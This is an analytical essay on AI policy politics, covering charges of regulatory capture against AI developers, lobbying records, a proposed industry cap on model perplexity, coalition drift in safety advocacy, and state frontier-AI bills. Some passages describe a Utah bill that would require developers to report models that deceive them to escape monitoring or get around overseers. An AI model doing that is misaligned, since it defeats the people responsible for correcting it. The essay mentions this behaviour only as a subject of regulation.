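In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on federal regulation, described how a moral campaign can help a business get the rule it wants. His example was the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on religious grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because legal shops could not compete with them that day. The two groups did not need to meet, and a politician could vote for the ban to please the bootleggers while publicly citing the Baptists' reasons.

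The bootlegger also cares about the details of the rule, which the Baptist may not notice. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, on all new coal power plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that environmental groups had ended up on the same side as eastern mining interests, whose high-sulphur coal would otherwise have lost customers. The environmentalists got a law against pollution, but it was more expensive and less effective than one Congress could have written.

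In AI policy, safety advocates are the obvious Baptists and frontier developers are the obvious bootleggers. But one person can be both. A chief executive may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and also notice which safety rules would hurt a competitor.

### How a fixed cost favours a large company

Suppose a law makes every AI developer, large or small, spend $10 million a year on tests, auditors and lawyers. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year and 25 percent for one that takes in $40 million. The smaller company might close or sell itself to the larger one, so the larger one might welcome the law even if it thought the tests were useless.

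A licensing requirement could hurt a small company more than a large one. If a regulator takes six months to approve a model, the large company can keep selling its old ones while it waits. A startup with no approved product earns nothing, and if it spends $3 million a month on salaries and computing, the delay costs it $18 million.

A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would in effect ban open-weight releases, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model and its developer cannot switch off those copies. Companies that keep their models private would then lose some of their cheapest competition.

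A law's effect on competition depends largely on which companies it covers. If the $10 million law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the startup would pay nothing, and the smallest company covered would pay 2 percent of its revenue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for companies above that same threshold, so if anything they give startups a slight advantage over the leaders. Even for a company just above the threshold, compliance costs much less than training a frontier model. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought it made no sense to worry about regulation keeping out new competitors in a business where one training run can cost a billion dollars.

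### The accusers and their evidence

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

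Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, so Sacks was right that the company had encouraged state regulation. But the law's revenue threshold makes it poorly suited to hurting startups. It might work better against Anthropic's larger rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big company may want its existing practices written into law, because complying costs it little and competitors have to match them. Anthropic has published a safety policy since 2023, and SB 53 requires other large developers to publish theirs. This gives Anthropic a modest advantage, but the public also benefits from seeing the policies.

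Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI startups, is more worried about the harm to open-source software. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he accused big AI companies of arguing that AI is dangerous in order to block free projects that compete with their products. He added that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. His charge would be strong against a law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, but it is weak against the state laws that have passed, which rely on transparency and, in Illinois, on audits.

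After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, several Republicans told Raw Story that the warnings about AI were a ploy (*'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings*, 2026). Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", an attempt to profit from political favours. Rick Scott of Florida recalled that when he was governor, people who asked him to regulate them really meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. None of them pointed to a particular clause that would benefit the companies. But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

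Another version of the charge is that warnings about AI serve as advertising for it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that proclaiming that a technology can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power" and therefore its market value. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" in the weeks before the company first sold shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). The warnings did not scare investors away, since the Associated Press called the sale the biggest ever. But investors could have been paying for the company's fast-growing business, so we can't tell from the size of the sale whether the warnings raised the price.

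Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with older industries. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, and the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of accidents. He thinks AI executives have a new strategy of talking about future catastrophes so that present harms look small. But the contrast also weakens his argument, because if frightening the public about a product were good for business, it is strange that the nuclear industry never tried it. Public fear of reactors led to stricter rules and cancelled plants.

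The advertising theory also doesn't explain why people with little to sell, such as Hinton, give the same warning. Some of the accusers have interests of their own, since Sacks and Ng both invest in companies that might face regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including some by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### What the companies lobbied for

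If frontier developers wanted strict rules to keep competitors out, they should have supported the strictest bills, but most opposed them. The best evidence for Cruz's charge is that Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. But TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against SB 1047. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position and told Cruz's committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release, even though that is the kind of rule most likely to protect OpenAI from new competitors.

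Anthropic sought to soften SB 1047, partly by removing the state's power to punish unsafe practices before any harm occurred, but then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and the company endorsed SB 53. OpenAI, by contrast, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or the European Union.

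Other parts of the industry campaigned openly against the warnings. Politico reported in 2024 that IBM and Meta were leading a lobbying effort, with help from Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, to persuade Congress that AI was more of a business opportunity than an existential danger. The lobbying seems to have worked on some members. Ted Lieu, who had said he was "freaked out" by frontier models a year earlier, now said he needed to know the specific threat before he could legislate.

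Election spending is divided in the same way. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first big donors to the industry's main super PAC. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic's donation is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest. But the super PAC's donors spent their money trying to defeat the people who write safety laws, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wants such laws as a shield.

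### What studies of lobbying have found

Kevin Wei, a fellow at RAND, and his colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. These opinions date from a time when there was very little AI regulation to capture, and the researchers did not contact anyone who worked at a developer of general-purpose AI. Still, the experts had seen much of the lobbying that outsiders cannot see. Wei and his colleagues also observed that many companies that favour regulation in public support it much less in private.

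*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) examined 100 articles, most of them news reports from around the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 instances of what it classifies as capture. Of the eleven recurring arguments it identified, the most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, and none was that AI might cause extinction. The study cannot show how much these arguments changed the law, and a quiet campaign for strict licensing might never have reached the newspapers. But it suggests that AI companies trying to shape regulation mostly ask for less of it.

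In the United States, companies can also submit written comments when a federal agency proposes a rule. Tran and colleagues compared the evidence in 2,664 such comments on AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained the most citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through comments alone. Companies that can arrange a private meeting may not need to put their best arguments in a public comment.

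*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers. It also points out that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, any of whom might try to capture an AI regulator to protect themselves. For example, lawyers could use a regulator created in response to a campaign about extinction to stop chatbots from giving legal advice.

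### A slowdown that would save money

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety", and Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and suggesting that the government let the biggest companies coordinate. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, made the more original charge that the real reason might be how fast the companies were spending money. It used the word "cartelization" for a self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up.

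AI companies could plausibly gain from agreeing to spend less. Suppose two companies each spend $50 billion a year on computing because each fears that the other will build a better model. If both cut their spending to $30 billion, each would save $20 billion and neither would fall behind the other. A company that made the cut alone would risk falling behind. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from making such an agreement, because their customers would get worse products.

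The safety case for slowing down has the same structure. Each company takes risks it would rather avoid, because its rival might not wait. A joint slowdown might therefore make the world safer and also save both companies a lot of money. Proof that Amodei wanted to save money would not show that he was lying about the danger.

A slowdown would also hurt the leaders. Smaller developers could catch up, and customers would pay less for a model that five other companies could match. So a slowdown makes financial sense for the leaders only if it binds smaller developers too. *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (Dayen, 2026) also noted that it would hurt the labs' suppliers and the Wall Street investors who profit from the boom. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was a natural opponent. AI companies therefore do not all have the same interest in this debate.

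### Choosing a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI offered a more specific plan. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry agree to limit how capable its models could become, using a shared metric called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so a lower score means better prediction.

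OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, most recently on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of roughly 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to pass a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

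This measure is a reasonable choice because developers can calculate it before they release a model or even finish training it, and without guessing which dangerous abilities to test for. But it would also suit OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75, so the second model looks much closer to the limit although it predicts no better. Pachocki did write that the limits would also use "other measurements", and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

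Altman and Brockman took up the idea of limits in an essay on 30 November, writing that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief noted that the essay named no outside verifier or government overseer, so the company would in effect oversee itself.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss figures but said that nobody could compare them with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code. He also argued that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. He warned that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". His example was two OpenAI models, GPT-4o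 and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

Kaplan's objections also suited his company, Anthropic, because a crude limit on perplexity per token would probably have stopped it first, and the index was Anthropic's own. But OpenAI's published results support him. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam and o1 solved 74 percent. A limit that treats those two models as equal would miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Kaplan also raised outside evaluators, which OpenAI's proposal did not include.

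The plan can be improved without settling whether Pachocki or Kaplan was sincere. An outside body could score every company's models per character on a text it keeps secret, and test them again after reinforcement learning. OpenAI would then lose any advantage it got from choosing the measure, and its motives would hardly matter if it still supported the limits.

### The charge that fits the record

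Little evidence supports the claim that companies made up the danger to sell their products, and the claim that they use safety laws to crush startups does not fit the laws that passed. The second claim would become much stronger if Congress created a licence with no exemption for small developers, or required developers to be able to switch off open-weight models.

There is better evidence that companies use fear of AI to shape how lawmakers respond to it. Most of them have opposed strict bills and then supported mild ones, preferably with preemption. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry are especially vulnerable to this, because they know they lack expertise and the people who have it work for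 the companies. This influence is redirection when the companies get something they already wanted, such as preemption or permission to coordinate, and the resulting safety standard is one they write and check themselves.

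## How allies change what is asked for

Safety advocates have too few committed supporters to pass a law by themselves, so they look for allies. Allies bring votes, members and money, but also their own demands. Advocates may not notice, or may not mind, when an ally tries to change a safety law to its own advantage, though they can recognize a company that does the same as an opponent.

### Co-optation and goal displacement

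The sociologist Philip Selznick described such an exchange in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. Agricultural colleges and the farm organisations close to them could have turned the region against the agency, so it let them run its farm programme, and in return they defended it in Congress. But these allies spoke mainly for better-off farmers and disliked public ownership of land, and the agency gradually adopted their views. It abandoned its policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs and sided against another federal agency that helped poor farmers.

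Selznick used the word "co-optation" for an organisation protecting itself by bringing outsiders into its decisions, which means giving up some control over its policy. People now also use the word when the outsiders take over a movement's name, staff or reputation for another purpose.

Goal displacement, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton, means that people start treating a means as the end. It can happen without any outsiders. A group might hold rallies to win a law on testing AI models, and later choose its demands by how many people each one draws to a rally.

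A coalition's demands can drift without anyone intending it. Suppose 100,000 people join a campaign about AI, 60,000 because of data centres near their homes, 30,000 because of what chatbots tell children, and 10,000 because they fear losing control of advanced AI. An organiser who wants a large turnout will hold the rally about data centres. That attracts more opponents of data centres, so the next rally will probably be about them too. A legislator can then satisfy most of the campaign by restricting data centre construction. If a law on chatbots follows, the 10,000 who fear losing control have to ask for tests of frontier models on their own, with about as much influence as they had at the start.

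A small group can also change what a campaign asks for if its members care more than everyone else. A few dozen people who attend every meeting will often decide its demands because the others don't care enough to argue.

### The name "AI safety"

Landau-Taylor, who predicted that warnings would lead governments to build AI, also described how the people giving the warnings lost control of their cause's name. They first called it "AI safety". He writes that groups with smaller worries than extinction then took up the term to borrow the authority of the scientists who had endorsed the warnings. The original group switched to "AI alignment" rather than fight over the name, but other groups took up that term too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which other groups were unlikely to want, but few of the people it described wanted to use it.

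Landau-Taylor argues that this happens because the movement has no agreed programme and no way to enforce one. Some members support legal safety tests, while others think such tests would make dangerous systems look safe. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead, while others want a treaty with China. They mostly agree only that AI should slow down somehow. So when a politician promotes something else as AI safety, nobody has the standing to say it isn't.

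This explains well why the movement could not defend its name, but an agreed programme would have helped only partly. "AI safety" is made up of ordinary words, and a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot has as much right to use them as anyone. Landau-Taylor does not identify any group that took the name to borrow authority, and many people may have been describing their own work. The confusion still helps legislators, who can promise AI safety, vote for age checks and claim to have kept the promise.

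PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, has a partial answer. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any reason for concern, provided they accept its proposals. A group like this can tell when someone speaking for it has departed from its programme, even if its members joined for different reasons.

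### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that advocates should not try to organise the public. He thinks complicated arguments about loss of control would persuade few people to join a movement, so organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and inequality, with a message simple enough to suit everyone.

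Members of a movement also become attached to its demands and may treat any change as a betrayal. Leicht considers this especially harmful for AI, because the right policy changes with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would by now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone could count the deaths. Leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to justify a new demand because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, and causes with more popular appeal could take over.

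His third worry is credibility. Legislators pay attention to a few thousand protesters because they see them as a sign of what many other voters think. If legislators learn that wealthy donors assembled the protesters, they may dismiss the protesters, and then dismiss people who came to the same view on their own. Opponents would also blame expert groups for whatever the protesters did, especially if both had the same funders.

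Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025) had already warned experts against changing their message to please politicians. It described policy groups that had suited the Biden administration and then rushed to say that their proposals would "beat China". Leicht expected Republican officials to see through this and Democrats to remember it when they returned to power. He also thought it made bad policy easier to defend. The Trump administration used the same language about winning an AI race when it scrapped limits on chip exports and opened the way for large sales to the Middle East. These groups had been repeating that language for months, although most of them would have opposed the decision.

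Later events have weakened some of Leicht's argument. He wrote that the movement had no single goal as ambitious as Brexit, but a year later Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would not need revising with every new model. Leicht also used the Brexit campaign as evidence that a movement's support does not transfer to new demands, citing the later weakness of the UK Independence Party. But Nigel Farage, that party's best-known leader, went on to lead Reform UK, which won about 14 percent of the vote in 2024 and led national polls the following year. His supporters seem to have kept the same grievance while their demands changed. This answers Leicht's point about rigidity, but it should make advocates more worried about where a movement might go.

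### The replies

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people outside the field), from the spring of 2026, answered that the public was already angry. It cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. If safety advocates stay out of public politics, other people will decide how to use that anger. Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, argued that Congress would act on AI one way or another and that the organised groups that took part would shape the law. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short post on the EA Forum (a website about how to do the most good), also argued that advocates should try to use the populist movement because it "is happening regardless".

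Another point in the replies is that elected officials answer to voters. Experts working quietly had achieved results such as safety institutes and parts of the EU's AI Act, but Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it was fairly moderate and experts had supported it. Officials risk little by undoing such measures if few voters would notice.

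Leicht agrees that public anger is useful. He credits it with defeating the moratorium on state AI laws, and objects only to professional advocates organising it. So the dispute is about whether organisers can strengthen the safety cause more than they weaken it through suspicion and drift.

Transformer's article cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This result could support either side, because a cause that ranks last probably needs allies to get into a law at all, but it is also the easiest part of a joint bill to drop.

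Some evidence supports Leicht's fear about credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a man for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. But neither episode seems to have greatly reduced the experts' access to lawmakers. Five months after the attack, Sanders was inviting senators to hear Hinton, and Republicans and Democrats were negotiating over a safety bill.

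### The alliance against the moratorium

The 2025 campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws was the first large test of an alliance. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a coalition that ran from Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI and did not want Congress to cancel it. Seventeen Republican governors defended their states' powers. Some evangelicals objected that nothing should supersede human beings, whom God made in his image.

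Few of these people were campaigning about loss of control, but they all wanted the Senate to delete the same provision, so the demand did not change. A coalition that only wants to stop something does not have to agree on what should replace it. Safety advocates preserved states' right to pass laws like SB 53 without giving up anything in return for the help.

Even so, the coalition nearly broke. Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some kinds of state law. If she had accepted exemptions for the causes she cared about most, states could still have lost the power to regulate frontier models. According to Woolf, the compromise collapsed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. So the safety advocates won partly because their allies refused a deal that might have met those allies' own demands.

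### Unions and the Pro-Human declaration

A coalition has more trouble agreeing on what it wants. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought activists from the left and right to New Orleans to ratify a declaration on AI policy. The institute's communications chief, Ben Cumming, named Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among those "fighting for the same thing". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed, but that the new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

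Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration. She told The Verge that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while", comparing the institute's outlook with the union's guidelines for AI in schools. The declaration includes a section on keeping humans in charge, but its demands also include "No AI Monopolies" and "Shared Prosperity", according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment news site.

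Safety advocates have their own reasons to fear a company with too much power, but many also fear a race among more companies, which breaking up a leading developer could cause. A declaration can include both aims without ranking them, but the drafter of a bill has to choose which comes first. Sanders's data centre moratorium shows the result of making every aim a condition. The declaration is also weak evidence about unions, because a union's signature does not show how it would respond if a senator offered job protections without model testing.

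### Humans First and the data centres

Humans First is a better test because it had to decide what to do with its supporters. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reported that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026, and that the center gave it a loan. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had also given the center more than $10 million. Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement, with McCoy running its left wing and Amy Kremer its right. Kremer is a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

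The arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair, and the left wing began to form a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the idea was great in theory, but the left and right "operate in completely different ways". According to Transformer, attacks from the right over the group's links to effective altruism, the movement behind the EA Forum, also played a significant part. Joe Allen, a writer from Bannon's circle who had helped create the group, left over the split.

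Humans First initially kept a strong safety demand. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that in May more than 60 Trump supporters signed the group's letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Few safety groups ask for more than that. But by July Humans First was co-hosting protests against data centres. At one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer found more than 30 people, most of whom knew little about the group beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, said her focus was on "opposing the data center". In September, Smith's *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026) called Humans First "an anti-data center group" and reported that it was about to start a bus tour called "Data Center Revolt".

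McCoy was right that the anger already existed, since Humans First had not recruited the people in Kenilworth. But almost exactly as Leicht had predicted, the group, which safety researchers had set up, was best known for a different cause within six months of its launch. It had not lost its original aim, since Kremer was still making the case for AI safety to members of Congress in July. A council member in New Jersey would nevertheless have heard a demand about one building, and could have met it without affecting how anyone tests a model.

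Siding with one party may also hurt an advocacy group. Leicht warned in 2025 that the Republicans might well lose the midterms and that groups close to them would then have trouble with Democrats. The Republicans lost both chambers in November 2026, and the new majority may not welcome a group led by Kremer, given her role in the 6 January rally. But a safety bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and she might help to find some.

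### The letter of September 2026

Allies don't always shift a demand away from safety. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon's resignation, a broad group of organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

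Consumer and child protection organisations signed a text that ranked frontier safety above part of their own agenda. The signatories asked first for binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government rather than the companies. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. Rules on children's chatbots appeared near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

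The summer's incidents probably made this easier, because loss of control was in the news and the Senate was already negotiating over it. The letter also had a precise list of minimum terms, which the Pro-Human declaration lacked. But the allies gave up little by signing it. Common Sense Media would have had a much harder decision if the Senate had offered a strong law on chatbots but no audits.

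### Child safety and frontier rules in Republican states

Critics have accused two AI safety groups of using child safety much as Landau-Taylor thinks others used AI safety. The groups are Encode AI, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 to give young people a voice on AI, and the Secure AI Project, whose chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. In early 2026 both groups promoted AI bills in Republican-controlled Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

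Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that on 14 January Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, who introduced HB 286 shortly afterwards. The groups commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, and Encode texted the results to voters. The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) described similar campaigns in the other two states, including nearly $50,000 spent on lobbying in Nebraska in under three months.

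The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* made the accusation most bluntly, calling the child safety language "mere window dressing" for a near copy of California's SB 53. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is not neutral, since he is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Transformer groups him with people who want few limits on AI. But there was an obvious reason to include child safety in the bills, because Trump's December 2025 order directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Tennessee senators that the duties on frontier developers fell "well outside any child safety exception".

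The groups deny that they hid anything. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, said Encode had worked with parents and policymakers of both parties, and had supported Cruz and the Trump administration on a law against sexual deepfakes. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to help protect "children and the public" from severe harm. In StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, argued that the Tennessee bill did fit the exception because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies built their models.

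The public statements support their position on concealment. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* presented the bill as a response to risks "to children and to public safety", and Deseret News (2026) described both parts of the bill. In Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent*, the sponsor also named both dangers. The timing of the donation proves little, because Doris had registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, which suggests the bill was probably in preparation well before Encode donated.

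The bills had much in common, but they differed in which companies owed duties to children:

| Bill | Developers with catastrophic-risk duties | Companies with child safety duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Over $500 million in revenue | The same developers, if their chatbot has 1 million monthly users | No floor vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Large frontier developers | These developers, and chatbot providers with 10 million monthly US users | Postponed indefinitely |
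| Tennessee HB 1898, as amended | Over $500 million in revenue | Providers of chatbots with $25 million in revenue and 1 million monthly users | Passed the House, died in the Senate |

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows how the two halves worked. Under one half, large developers would have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as a loss of control that injured someone or a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring. The definition of catastrophe matches SB 53's, so The Dossier was right about where this half came from.

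But the bill's child safety rules would also have bound companies, so the parents who testified for it would have gained real protections for children. A developer with a popular chatbot would have needed a separate plan to keep it from causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and outsiders would have had to assess how well the plan worked. The developer would also have had to report incidents involving children, and a first violation could have cost $1 million.

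The Utah bill would have done less for children than its supporters might have expected, because its child safety duties applied only to companies that also trained frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue. Families have sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the deaths of teenagers, but the company was probably far too small for the bill to cover. Someone who started from the danger to children would hardly have chosen these limits, which make sense for a law about catastrophic risk to which the drafters added child safety. Utah legislators who wanted to regulate companion chatbots had a separate bill, HB 438.

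HB 286 was therefore a bundle, like the packages in Congress, and its backers were open about both parts. Redirection would have meant using the parents' testimony to pass the frontier rules and then dropping the child protection plan. In Tennessee, by contrast, amendments made after the White House reviewed the state's bill narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk and reduced what companies had to disclose, but made the protections for minors stronger and more specific. StateScoop could not establish which of these changes the White House had asked for.

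The episode is also awkward for Leicht, who had praised Encode as the alternative to a mass movement because it combined its appeal to young people with a narrow campaign against child sexual abuse material. He thought groups like this would attract less suspicion if people did not see them as mainly about AI safety. But once reporters traced their funding, that same quality made the groups look as if they were hiding something, and critics called them a front for wealthy donors.

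Attaching the frontier rules to child safety did not save any of them. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that Utah's bill passed its House committee unanimously. Axios reported that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable". In *The White House is wrong* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies accused the administration of breaking its promise to leave child safety laws alone, but the bill never reached a vote of the full House. Tennessee's bill had fifteen Republican sponsors and one Democratic sponsor (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026), but the Senate version died on 24 April (BillTrack50, 2026).

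Bills about children alone did better, though not everywhere. Utah's HB 438 passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, as KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reported. In Nebraska, legislators added a separate chatbot safety act to a bill on farm data and passed it 49 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act* (2026). It became law on 17 April. The state's bill on frontier models ended the same day, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

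## What happened after earlier alarms

Newsom signed California's SB 53 only in 2025, and most other bills on frontier AI have failed or are still waiting for a vote, so nobody yet knows what happens to such laws once the alarm fades. The consequences of older warnings have had decades to appear. The four questions about AI bills apply equally well to those earlier cases (did the backers already want the measure, would it reduce the danger, did it need the warning, and did it displace something better).

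### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis officials raised taxes, started programmes and took new powers over business. They gave up much of this afterwards, but not all, so each crisis began with a larger government than the one before. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. An agency might grow from 1,000 employees to 5,000 during a war, then shrink only to 2,000 in peacetime. Econlib's *Government Growth* gives the real example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

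One reason is that a crisis leaves behind agencies and legal precedents, which remain unless somebody works to remove them. An essay from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more weight on a change in people's attitudes, arguing that once they have seen the government use a power, they think differently about the next request for one.

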